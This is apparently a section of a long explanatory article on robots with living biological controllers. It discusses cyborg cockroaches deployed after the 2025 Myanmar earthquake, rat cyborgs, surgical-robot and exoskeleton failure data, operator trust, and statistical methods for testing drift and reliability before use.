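Cyborg insects have worked at a real disaster site. After the earthquake in Myanmar on 28 March 2025, Singapore sent ten Madagascar hissing cockroaches with its rescue team. The insects carried infrared cameras but no injectors. Software searched the images for signs of human life, and engineers passed the results to the rescuers.

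The first search, on 31 March, was at a collapsed hospital. According to The Star's *Singapore's cyborg cockroaches helping with search-and-rescue efforts in Myanmar quake* (2025), dogs had already covered part of the site, and the cockroaches spent about 45 minutes checking deeper under the rubble. In the HTX article *Operation Lionheart*, Lim (2025) counts five deployments to 12 sites in total.

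The Singapore government's own account, the Public Service Division's *From Lab to Rubble* (2026), confirms that the cockroaches found no survivors, although its subtitle says that they "saved lives". There may have been nobody alive in the places they reached, so the result doesn't show whether they searched badly or how often they would miss a survivor. If they did miss one, rescuers could go elsewhere.

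One of the engineers told The Star that the team had run into technical issues and that testing in Singapore was very different, but did not say what went wrong. The Public Service Division says the electronics can run for four hours. None of these accounts gives how often a cockroach ignored a command or left its route, so the deployment shows that people can use cyborg insects in a disaster, but not how predictable the insects are there.

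### Rats that learn to follow signals

Rats can be steered through learning instead of reflex. In *Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2016) placed electrodes in the parts of a rat's brain that receive touch from its whiskers and in a pathway involved in reward. Stimulating one side feels to the rat like a touch on the whiskers of that side. If the rat turns towards the touch, it receives a pulse in the reward pathway. An insect turns away from a touch on its antenna by reflex, without any training.

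Training a rat by hand takes one to two weeks, at one or two hours a day, and the rat needs retraining to keep the skill. Yu and colleagues automated the training for three rats with a camera and a computer. They note that a rat may move without a signal, or go the wrong way despite a correct signal. From the start, some rats preferred turning left and others right.

To finish the training, a rat had to make eight correct turns in a row. A rat that guessed would do this only once in 256 attempts, so the test shows that the rat has learned, but not that it is reliable. A rat that turns correctly 80% of the time has a 17% chance of getting eight in a row right, and will probably pass if it can keep trying.

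Stimulating other brain sites can steer a rat without training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* that some of these sites work by producing an unpleasant feeling, which may make the animal irritable. Their review also describes a rat robot that navigated by itself using reward stimulation and an onboard camera, but succeeded only 65% of the time among barriers. Operators need to know when a trained animal last practised and how many signals an insect has just received.

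### From a cockroach to a powerful robot

The cockroach results can't be used to estimate failure rates for a stretcher-carrying or surgical robot. Habituation in an antenna and weakening responses in a culture may look alike, but they happen in different tissue and at different speeds. An insect can also still walk and keep its balance if its steering signal fails, whereas a robot that depends on a culture for its movements may have no comparable backup.

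Larger machines can have a delay much like the injector's. Any robot that commits to an action some time before carrying it out can move in the meantime.

A large robot could do much more harm than a cockroach carrying an injector. A burrowing cockroach with its injector weighs about 57 grams and walks at 8 millimetres per second, so it has around two millionths of a joule of kinetic energy. A 50-kilogram robot moving at one metre per second has 25 joules, over ten million times as much. The danger in the Queensland experiment came from the needle on the cockroach's back. If a robot holding a scalpel or a patient made the same small turn as the cockroach, it could cause a serious injury.

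## How an unexpected action reaches the operator

No hospital is known to use a living controller, so the evidence about injuries comes from conventional surgical robots and exoskeletons. The evidence about people's reactions comes from experiments with ordinary robots.

A wrong command can hurt someone in five ways:

- The robot moves when or where nobody expects it to, and hits a person.
- It makes the right movement with too much force.
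- It stops, or does nothing, when someone is relying on it to act.
- It gives a rescuer false information, for example that a dangerous space is safe.
- It returns control to a person too late for them to prevent the harm.

One hazard can lead to another. For example, if an exoskeleton stops in mid-step, it may fall and hit the therapist who moves in to catch the patient.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

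Suppose a robot is moving at speed v, a person or a safety device takes time t to react, and the brakes then slow the robot at a constant rate a. Its stopping distance is

s = vt + v²/2a

The first part is the distance the robot covers before braking begins. The second is the braking distance, since braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. With braking of 2 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Automatic reaction (0.2 s) | Human reaction (1 s) |
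| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 m/s | 1.1 cm | 5.1 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 16 cm | 56 cm |
| 1 m/s | 45 cm | 125 cm |

At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 50 centimetres of its 56-centimetre stopping distance before the brakes come on. Braking twice as hard would shorten that distance by only about 3 centimetres, while the automatic reaction shortens it by 40. The slowest speed matters in surgery, where an extra 5 centimetres could push an instrument through an organ.

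The one-second reaction time applies only if the operator sees at once that the movement is wrong. If they spend another second wondering whether the robot is adjusting to something they can't see, the robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 106 centimetres. People who know that a controller adapts have more reason to hesitate.

### In the operating theatre

The da Vinci is a widely used surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms reproduce the movements inside the patient. The arms can't reach the surgeon, but they can hit the assistant at the bedside. Injuries to surgeons seem to be rare. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 410 injury reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in two of them a surgeon felt an electric shock at the console.

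In robotic surgery, the patient is much more exposed than the operator. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) lists a gallbladder operation in which a robot arm moved spontaneously and cut the patient's liver. The claim alleged improper use as well as a malfunction, and the case settled for $700,000.

Excessive force is hard to notice from the console. According to Keenan and colleagues, only the newest da Vinci model gives the surgeon a sense of touch, and users of other systems judge the tension in tissue by eye. They add that surgeons may be slower to recognise bleeding or a perforated organ because of their distance from the patient. If a living controller began to press harder for the same hand movement, the surgeon might see the damage before noticing the extra force.

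An unexpected stop can be as dangerous as an unexpected movement. The table shows three types of problem that Alemzadeh and colleagues found in FDA reports from 2000 to 2013. A single report can involve more than one type.

| Problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Surgeon switched to a non-robotic method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 9% |
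| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 62% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53% |

"Unintended operation" covers uncontrolled movements, instruments that didn't work and instruments that the robot failed to recognise. A system error means the robot's safety mechanism detected a fault and halted it, sometimes permanently. About 5% of the reports of unintended operation and about 4% of the reports of system errors involved an injury. Reporters decide what to submit, so these percentages don't give the risk of either event, but they are a reason not to assume that stopping during an operation is harmless.

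### Beside an exoskeleton

A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the legs of a person who can't walk unaided. The patient wears the machine, so any wrong movement reaches them immediately. A therapist is also exposed because they stand within reach to prevent falls.

In April 2025 the French manufacturer Wandercraft warned that its Atalante X could lose its balance sideways and make the patient fall. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025), the company told trained operators to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout every session until it could provide further instructions. The recall covered three machines, and the FDA lists the cause as "use error". Holding the handles protects the patient but keeps the operator next to a machine that may fall.

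*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes an experiment in which programming errors made two participants fall a total of three times over six days of training. An overhead tether caught them. A third participant fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches, so the walking controller was not the main cause of falls.

Injuries can also happen without a fall. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, two fractures related to the exoskeleton occurred while participants were first standing and stepping. X-rays suggested that the heel bones might already have been broken. After the researchers added foot X-rays to their screening, they saw no more fractures related to the exoskeleton.

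The FDA's *TPLC* page for powered exoskeletons lists 17 reports from 2021 to 2025, with bone fractures as the most common harm to patients. In seven of them, nobody had identified a problem with the device or its use. The page has no category for injuries to therapists, so it can't show how often they are hurt. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* notes that the FDA's list of risks includes unintended movement and unexpected stops.

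### At a disaster site

A rescuer who carries a stretcher with a robot faces the same dangers from contact and force as a therapist. A search robot can also cause harm from a distance. If it wrongly reports that a space is stable, a rescuer may crawl in, and if it wrongly reports that a space is empty, the team may leave a survivor behind.

Drift can change what such a report means without changing its wording. In an invented example, one space in five contains a survivor, and the robot finds 90% of survivors and never raises a false alarm. After a report of "nobody found", the chance that someone is there is about 2%. If the robot's detection rate drops to 60%, the chance after the same report is about 9%.

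The same could happen with the cockroaches in Myanmar, whose movements affected where their cameras pointed. If an insect avoided one corner, that corner would look empty of survivors.

Rescuers may also trust bad advice. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people searched outdoors with a robot for cubes carrying parts of a code. They then took a reasoning test, waiting for the robot's recommended answer before giving their own. They weren't told whether either answer was right. The study's subtitle summarises the result as "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". Rescue teams often lack feedback too, because they may never learn whether a space they skipped was empty.

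### How often surgical robots go wrong

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) is the newest large analysis of the FDA's reports. It found 66,651 reports about da Vinci systems from January 2015 to June 2025, a period with an estimated 15.9 million operations. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55 of injuries and 3 of deaths. For every 100,000 operations, surgeons switched to another method in 22 and abandoned 2.

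A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 86 earlier death reports. The people who made the reports attributed half the deaths to the inherent risks and complications of surgery, and almost a third of the reports gave no cause.

Many malfunctions also go unreported. US manufacturers, distributors and hospitals have to report certain events, while doctors and patients can do so voluntarily. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that manufacturers and distributors had submitted 98% of the reports and 2% were voluntary. The reported malfunctions amounted to 0.46% of operations, compared with an average of 3% in studies from individual hospitals.

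Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million procedures and got a figure between the two. They estimate that malfunctions occur in 1% of procedures and injure a patient in about one in 10,000. Their injury rate is lower than Hsieh and Huang's, probably because it counts only injuries caused by a malfunction.

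A change in how incidents are reported can be mistaken for a change in safety. Reports of broken da Vinci instruments jumped after mid-2012, when the manufacturer changed its reporting practices, shortly before press coverage increased. In Australia, reports about robots for joint replacement rose from 16 in 2024 to 48 in 2025. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* explains that suitable counts of procedures exist for only two financial years, so nobody can calculate a long-term rate. Industry submitted 137 of the 140 reports in that analysis, and health services submitted three.

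None of these figures measures the risk from a living controller, and figures for one conventional robot don't even transfer well to another. The da Vinci SP had about 30 times as many reported injuries per operation as the da Vinci X and Xi. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* cites a study that found technical failures in 14% of operations with the newer Hugo robot and 0.5% with the da Vinci, but the review found no reports that Hugo's malfunctions had harmed patients.

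Drift might also go unreported more often than the faults such databases usually record. A hospital can return a broken instrument to the manufacturer, but a surgeon who compensates for a slight change in the robot's response may not think there is anything to report.

### Where drift fits among robot failures

Engineers separate the cause of a failure from its effect. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) defines a fault as whatever puts the system into a bad state, an error as that state, and a failure as the resulting departure from correct behaviour. In a robot with a living controller, an ageing electrode could be the fault, an incorrectly decoded response the error, and a wrong turn the failure.

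Honig and Oron-Gilad describe a classification that Carlson and Murphy based on ground robots used in urban search and rescue and by the military. It separates physical failures from human ones and also sorts failures by whether they end the mission and whether the team can repair them with the tools it has brought. A failed culture would be hard to repair in the field, because even a rescue team with a spare would need to fit the decoder to the new tissue and test the robot again.

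Honig and Oron-Gilad separate technical failures, caused by hardware or software, from interaction failures, caused by the environment, other machines or people. Drift doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it can occur in healthy tissue with unchanged software.

*RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of reactions to medical-robot failures, separates errors inside the robot from errors that a user experiences, which can occur even when the hardware and software work correctly. Task-aligned adaptation could cause user-experienced errors. For example, if a robot learns to hand over an instrument half a second sooner, its designers may record an improvement, but a nurse whose hand is still in the way experiences a failure.

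In *When neuro-robots go wrong*, Khan and Olds (2023) expect interaction failures and algorithm failures to matter most for robots that imitate the brain and work alongside people. These robots contain no living tissue, but they too change their behaviour with experience.

### When experience becomes misleading

People can learn to work with an imperfect robot if its imperfections stay the same. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes earlier work in which professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they got better at anticipating its patterns. In another study, people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions even though its error rate stayed constant.

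Working directly with a robot encourages this kind of learning. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with a physical robot based their trust on being near it and watching it. Observation is a sensible basis for trust, but they can only observe what the robot has already done.

An operator who has no way of knowing that the tissue has changed can overestimate how much evidence they have that the robot is reliable. If a robot completes 50 handovers without an error, and its behaviour hasn't changed, the operator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 6%. But if the tissue changed after the fortieth handover, only the last ten are evidence about the present controller. With the same confidence, ten successes rule out only error rates above about 26%.

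When a software update changes a conventional robot, the manufacturer can at least tell the operator the date, but when living tissue drifts, there may be no one who knows when the robot's behaviour changed.

### Which failures people notice

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the choice. The researchers turned these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the score changed after different failures, each seen by about 30 people.

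| What the robot did | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

People judged the robot least harshly when it did the wrong thing smoothly, and 42% of those who saw it throw away the flask thought it had succeeded. The evidence that the failures differed overall is weak, because the result narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for multiple tests.

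If a culture chose the wrong direction and conventional software carried out the movement, the robot could move smoothly and look confident while making an error. This kind of failure counted least against the robot in this experiment. Applying that result to robots controlled by cultures is an inference, and an operator who knew the task well would probably notice more than someone watching a short video.

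Participants also regained confidence after seeing the robot succeed, which is reasonable if its failures are occasional accidents. But if the controller is living tissue that changes over time, a few successes may show only that it is working well at the moment. The pole-balancing organoids also worked well before they lost their training.

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested repeated failures in person. Their 54 participants solved six puzzles with a robot, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth. The robot made the same error each time for 18 people, while for the other 36 it froze once, misplaced a piece once and failed to grip a piece once. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure.

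After the second failure, people who had seen two different errors rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same error twice. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups at either point. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that varied failures are worse for operators. None of the errors could hurt anyone, which may have made them easier to forgive.

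When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged that something might have gone wrong, even if it couldn't identify the problem. A robot with a living controller would need a way to detect drift before it could give such a warning.

*Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a systematic review, reports that unpredictable robots can lower trust or raise anxiety, and warns that too much or too little trust can lead to unwanted behaviour. An operator who distrusts a robot may override a correct action, and one who trusts it too much may not be watching when it goes wrong.

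### Workload and taking over

The evidence on workload is mixed. *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* cites earlier work in which operators who saw a robot as unreliable or unpredictable had a higher mental workload because they put more effort into checking it. But in *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, a wearable gripper's errors significantly lowered users' trust without significantly changing their workload or the time they took, and users usually recovered without dropping the object. Small errors that a person can feel and correct by hand may not add much work.

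Other demands on an operator's attention can make it harder to correct the robot. In *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions*, a robot helped people dress while they memorised letters on a screen and dealt with unexpected events. Only two participants avoided dressing failures, and they gave the most wrong answers in the memory task. A surgeon watching for bleeding or a rescuer listening for a collapse could face a similar trade-off between that task and correcting the robot.

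*Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that participants tended to delegate more to a robot after mentally demanding tasks. An operator might therefore rely on the robot more when they have less attention left to check the result.

Bets and questionnaires can't measure how quickly an operator would take over from a drifting controller. The operator has to notice the change, decide that it is a fault, reach the control and work out what the robot was doing. If this takes three seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 1.6 metres before it stops. Even then, the operator can't take back some actions. In the injection trials, two cockroaches turned after the operator had triggered the syringe.

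Stopping the robot is also much quicker than taking over its task. *Spine robots' hidden costs* (Becker's Spine Review) summarises an analysis of more than 1,300 FDA reports about two spine-surgery robots. The reported events delayed operations by 58 minutes on average, and surgeons abandoned the robot in 34% of cases, which led to longer delays. Reports probably overrepresent serious problems, so a typical fault may cause a shorter delay.

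A late decision can prolong the danger. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic method. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers also point to inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures. In that case the robot had at least displayed an error. If a living controller drifted gradually, the surgeon might have no clear moment to take over.

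## How unpredictability could be measured before use

Operators may not notice gradual drift, so testers would have to check for it both before a robot starts work and while it is in service. A full test programme for living controllers has so far only been proposed. Researchers have tried several parts of it on cultures and organoids, but mostly to study the tissue rather than to decide whether a machine was safe.

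Schottlender and colleagues list the measures already in use, such as accuracy, response delay, variation in that delay, the share of tasks completed and the time until failure. Laboratories have no common benchmark. These measures mostly describe performance, whereas a test of unpredictability has to compare what the robot does with what someone expected it to do.

### Repeating the same input

A tester could write down how likely each command is, then give the robot the same input many times. Let f be the forecast probability of a left turn and p the robot's true probability of turning left. The error on each trial is the squared difference between f and the result, which is 1 for a left turn and 0 for anything else. Over many trials, the average is

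forecast error = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Part of the mean squared error in a tester's forecasts comes from the robot's own variability, and the rest comes from mistaken or outdated forecasts. If the robot turns left 80% of the time and the tester knows this, the error is 0.16. If drift lowers the rate to 60% while the tester still expects 80%, the error rises to 0.28, of which 0.04 comes from the outdated forecast.

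This score is a proposal for living controllers, but the laboratory procedure already exists. Nieus and colleagues repeated each stimulus 60 times in random order, which keeps a slow change in the tissue from being mistaken for a difference between stimuli. With 60 trials, an 80% rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to 2 points takes about 1,500 trials, or more than four hours at ten seconds each. In the light-pulse experiments by Kim and colleagues, responses to different inputs had begun to overlap after about four hours, so the tissue may change during a test this long.

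Tests with isolated inputs also miss the effects of feedback. In the digit experiment from *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, a single culture classified 0s and 1s, first without feedback and then with it. Accuracy fell from 86% to 62% with one way of encoding the images, and from 73% to 53%, close to chance, with another. Only the best combination of encoder and decoder improved, from 92% to 96%. These figures come from the best session for each method, and the best combination had 55 sessions while the others had at most seven, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Even so, someone who tested only without feedback would have expected much higher accuracy from most of them.

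### Comparing cultures

Each culture needs its own score. Zhou and colleagues combined the scores of several cultures for each setting, which makes sense when searching for good settings but can hide one culture that behaves badly. A safety test would report the worst score alongside the average.

Some laboratories already screen their neural cultures. *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity in Invertebrates* describes a procedure that Chiappalone and coworkers developed for plasticity experiments. They kept a culture only if its spontaneous firing was high enough and stayed steady, and they also checked how it responded to slow stimulation. A robot maker could do the same, but it would have to screen every replacement culture, and some cultures would pass and later become unstable.

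Testing only a small number of cultures limits what a comparison can show. If 26 cultures all pass, up to about 11% of future cultures could still be bad, at 95% confidence, because 0.89²⁶ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cultures. Kim and colleagues recorded more than 500 samples for a few minutes each, so testing 300 cultures is feasible with a simple recording. A full robot test on that many would be very expensive.

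### Drift over hours and days

Takehana, Akita and Takahashi (2026), in *Dynamic sampling of non-stationary spontaneous activity in dissociated neuronal networks*, made nine 34-hour recordings of rat neurons without stimulating them. They followed 529 neighbouring electrodes and identified the 100 most active in each half-hour. By the end, 47.8% of the original 100 had dropped out of the top 100. This figure is a simple measure of drift that a robot's own chip could calculate, although some of the electrodes that dropped out may have been near the cut-off and changed only slightly.

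The same study shows how a drift test can miss activity. The chip has 26,400 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at once. By the end of the 529-electrode test, a program that kept choosing new electrodes captured 17.2 percentage points more of the available spikes than one that kept the original 100. Schröter, Cardes and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* that reading only some electrodes can miss important information elsewhere. Choosing new electrodes would keep the signal strong but change the decoder's input, so the decoder would need refitting.

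Other responses are steadier. *Learning populations with hubs govern the initiation and propagation of spontaneous bursts* describes cultures that received the same stimulus every 30 minutes for four hours after training. The neurons involved in the learned response kept responding within a stable range. Four hours might cover a long operation, but the result doesn't show whether the responses would stay stable over a week in a hospital.

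Testers could adapt the design Wagenaar and colleagues used to separate drift from the effects of stimulation. The team sent a pulse to one of 59 electrodes every three seconds for an hour and mapped the average response to each electrode. Testers could make two such maps before a shift, to measure normal drift, and one after it. However, each map takes 1,200 pulses, which may change the tissue.

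An organoid's response may depend more on how much it has been stimulated than on its age. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, two organoids received ten stimuli on each of five days within a week, while a third organoid of the same age received its first stimuli on day 7. That day, the third organoid responded on about 93% of the electrodes and the other two on about 10%. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that testers should count stimuli as well as days.

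### Unfamiliar inputs

To test how the robot handles unfamiliar inputs, engineers could withhold some objects, lighting conditions and movements while they fit the decoder and train the tissue, then present them to the robot. They would count safe stops separately from confident wrong turns.

Experiments with living controllers have done little testing with unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and colleagues repeated the same food positions in every episode, and their encoder could send only three odour signals. When the digit experiment grew from two digits to four, accuracy with feedback fell from 95.6% to 50.6%, while the accuracy expected from guessing fell from 50% to 25%. This tested a harder task rather than unfamiliar inputs, but it shows that success with a small set of inputs may not carry over to a larger one.

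Testers can hold back only the inputs they think of. They would also have to present them to the camera or touch sensor, not directly to the electrodes, because an encoder may turn an unfamiliar obstacle into the same pulses as a familiar one, and the tissue would then respond normally to the wrong information.

### Recovery and deterioration

To test recovery, engineers would disturb the tissue with a long pause, a feeding, a slight temperature change or a burst of strong stimulation. They would then measure how long its responses took to return to their earlier range, and how often they didn't return. Existing experiments provide only limited evidence about recovery. The pole-balancing organoids lost their training during a 45-minute rest, while the culture in the digit experiment rested for three hours after each three-hour session. Engineers would also need more than one measure, because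 in Keren and Marom's experiments, feedback held the response probability at its target while the tissue's sensitivity changed.

To test the effects of deterioration, engineers would run some cultures until they failed, mainly to see whether the robot stopped receiving commands before it started receiving wrong ones. *Information encoding and decoding in in-vitro neural networks on micro electrode arrays* reports that activity in two networks began to fall rapidly on days 23 and 27. Takehana and colleagues could rely on stable recordings for only about 34 hours with roughly a millilitre of fluid on the chip. Neither group was controlling a robot. A run-to-failure test destroys the culture, so its result applies only to similar cultures. Tissue that declines with age may also fail differently from tissue that overheats or becomes infected.

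### What failure-free hours can show

Wrong turns are common enough to count, but dangerous failures should be so rare that a test may not produce any. If they happen at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

Three thousand clean hours therefore support a limit of about one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours.

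*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates the chance that a system will keep working from how long it has already run without failure. If nothing else is known about the system, the chance that it lasts another t hours after n hours without failure is n/(n + t). After 3,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 3,000 and a 95% chance of lasting another 158.

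Both calculations assume a constant failure rate. Suppose a robot has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours until hour 2,900, when drift raises the rate to one per 100 hours. It has a 28% chance of finishing 3,000 hours without a failure. The formula would then give a limit of one per 1,000 hours, a tenth of the current rate. If the testers knew when the tissue had changed, they would count only the last 100 hours and get a limit of about one per 33 hours.

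The number of cultures matters too. The Cortical Labs and Honda study ran for about 4,000 hours with 26 cultures. A safety trial of the same size could run without dangerous failures either on one unchanging device or with its hours split equally among 26 cultures.

| | One device for 4,000 hours | 26 cultures for about 154 hours each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% limit on the average failure rate | 1 per 1,333 hours | 1 per 1,333 hours |
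| 95% limit for one culture on its own record | 1 per 1,333 hours | 1 per 51 hours |
| Longest period tested | 5.5 months | 6.4 days |

The limit on the average is the same because the formula uses only total hours. But one bad culture that failed once every 51 hours on average would have a 5% chance of completing its 154 hours without failing, and none of the cultures would run long enough to show what happens in the second week. Testing the single device would show that, but would reveal very little about its replacement.

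Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a production method's next product will succeed. If all n earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known about the method, the chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For neural cultures, that gives 67% after one success and 96% after 26 successes with no failures. Littlewood and Strigini consider such estimates probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones.

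A trial of a robot with replaceable tissue would have to run many cultures, each for its full service life. Suppose the tissue works for 1,000 hours and the maker wants evidence that the failure rate is no more than one per 1,000 hours in each 100-hour stage of its life. Each stage needs 3,000 hours without a failure, so the trial would run 30 cultures for 1,000 hours each, or 30,000 hours in total.

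### Very rare failures

For the most critical systems, such trials would take impossibly long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing until one failure occurred would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing, because engineers must estimate the rate at each point in its working life.

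Living neural cultures are harder to test before use than software. Engineers can set a program to the state it would reach after 500 hours, but they can get a 500-hour-old culture only by keeping one for 500 hours. Software tests can also run faster than real time, while a culture works at its own speed however fast the computer is. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges each result then matter more.

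A hospital robot may not need to be as reliable as an aircraft. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as a case where a moderately dependable machine could reduce risk, because people doing the same task are also prone to failure. But even moderate reliability could be hard to demonstrate. A year without failure would only support a claim that a culture fails no more than about once per 2,900 hours, and by then the culture might not have long to live.

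Other evidence, such as good design or experience with similar products, can support a somewhat stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini don't think it is enough. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses claiming accidents are improbable enough to allow operation are often wrong.

### Testing in stages and causing faults on purpose

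A programme in stages could find many failures before anyone is within reach of the robot:

1. The living culture controls a simulated robot.
2. It controls the real robot in an empty room, with weights or dummies in place of people.
3. Trained staff use the robot at low speed and force, with a second person ready to stop it.

Researchers have done the first stage with Pong, pole balancing and grid navigation, and something like the second with small wheeled robots, though not as safety tests. The deployment of cockroaches in Myanmar is the closest case to the third stage, but they were very unlikely to injure their operators.

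A simulation may leave out a bending arm or a slippery floor, and a dummy won't react as a person might, by pulling harder on a stretcher handle when the robot moves the wrong way. In supervised use, staff may correct an error before it causes harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots, warns that a robot may have no recorded harm because of limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. It recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections as well as accidents.

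At every stage, engineers could cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. Liu and colleagues did a simple version with recorded data, so the organoids were never exposed to a fault. A fuller test would disconnect electrodes, weaken the stimulation by a fifth, add electrical noise that looks like spikes or delay the commands. Engineers could also stop a pump or let the tissue cool, using spare cultures. They would need to repeat these tests on tissue of several ages, because older tissue may react differently.

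The tests should also cover the robot's protective systems. These may include a safety filter, which is a separate conventional system that checks each command, and a simpler, verified fallback controller that takes over when the main one is unreliable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that when a controller adapts, its monitor's settings and its safety filter may no longer suit it. It recommends testing the updated controller together with its monitor, filter and fallback. The tests would still not cover faults that nobody thought to inject.

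### When to test again

Recent work on robots that learn during use treats assurance as something engineers have to maintain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists adaptation during use among the changes that call for a review, along with new sensors, tools, tasks and users. Minor changes may need only a targeted test, while a change to core behaviour may require a new evaluation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes updates that need only a local check from changes that undo several safety claims at once. By this reasoning, a new nutrient pump might need a local check, but engineers would have to repeat most of the tests for a new culture.

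It is hard to tell when drift has occurred. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a tool, demonstrated on a nuclear inspection robot, that rebuilds the safety argument whenever the formal specification or its verification results change. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) applies mathematical checks to models of several robots, including one that adapts when it finds a new type of screw. Engineers could use these methods for the software around a culture, but not to detect drift in the culture itself, because drift does not change the specification and no verified model of the tissue exists.

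Tests done before a change can sometimes still count as partial evidence of safety afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a self-driving car's safe record in winter should count in summer. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. That figure depends on being 90% confident, from data about driving conditions, that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They leave changes to the vehicle itself for future work. If a controller's living tissue drifted, engineers would have no comparable reason to assume that its new state was at least as safe as the old one.

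The triggers for a retest would therefore have to include measurements as well as known events. A reasonable list, which nobody has tried as a whole on a living controller, is:

- a new culture, a refitted decoder or a different set of electrodes
- a life-support fault, a missed feeding or a longer rest than the tests covered
- a fixed number of working hours or stimuli since the last full test
- responses outside the range recorded during testing
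- slower work, or more frequent corrections by the operator or safety filter
- any injury or near miss.

A trigger based on measurements has to ignore ordinary random variation. *Improving the Performance of Robust Control through Event-Triggered Learning* (2022) describes a test for conventional controllers that compares measured performance with the range expected from a mathematical model. The test limits false alarms and, when it detects a change, returns the machine to a more cautious controller. For a neural culture, engineers would instead have to establish the normal range by measuring the culture repeatedly.

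### A short check before each use

A few minutes of testing could detect a dead culture or a large change, but would probably miss a moderate change. Suppose a robot normally gives the wrong command 5% of the time, and a technician rejects it if it makes too many errors on a set of test inputs. The table shows how often two such checks would reject the robot.

| Actual error rate | 20 inputs, reject at 4 errors | 200 inputs, reject at 17 errors |
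| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (normal) | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% | 79% |
| 30% | 89% | nearly 100% |

The short check misses a doubling of the error rate 87% of the time. The longer check detects it much more reliably, but at ten seconds per input it takes more than half an hour, compared with just over three minutes for the short one. The extra stimulation could also tire the tissue before the robot is used.

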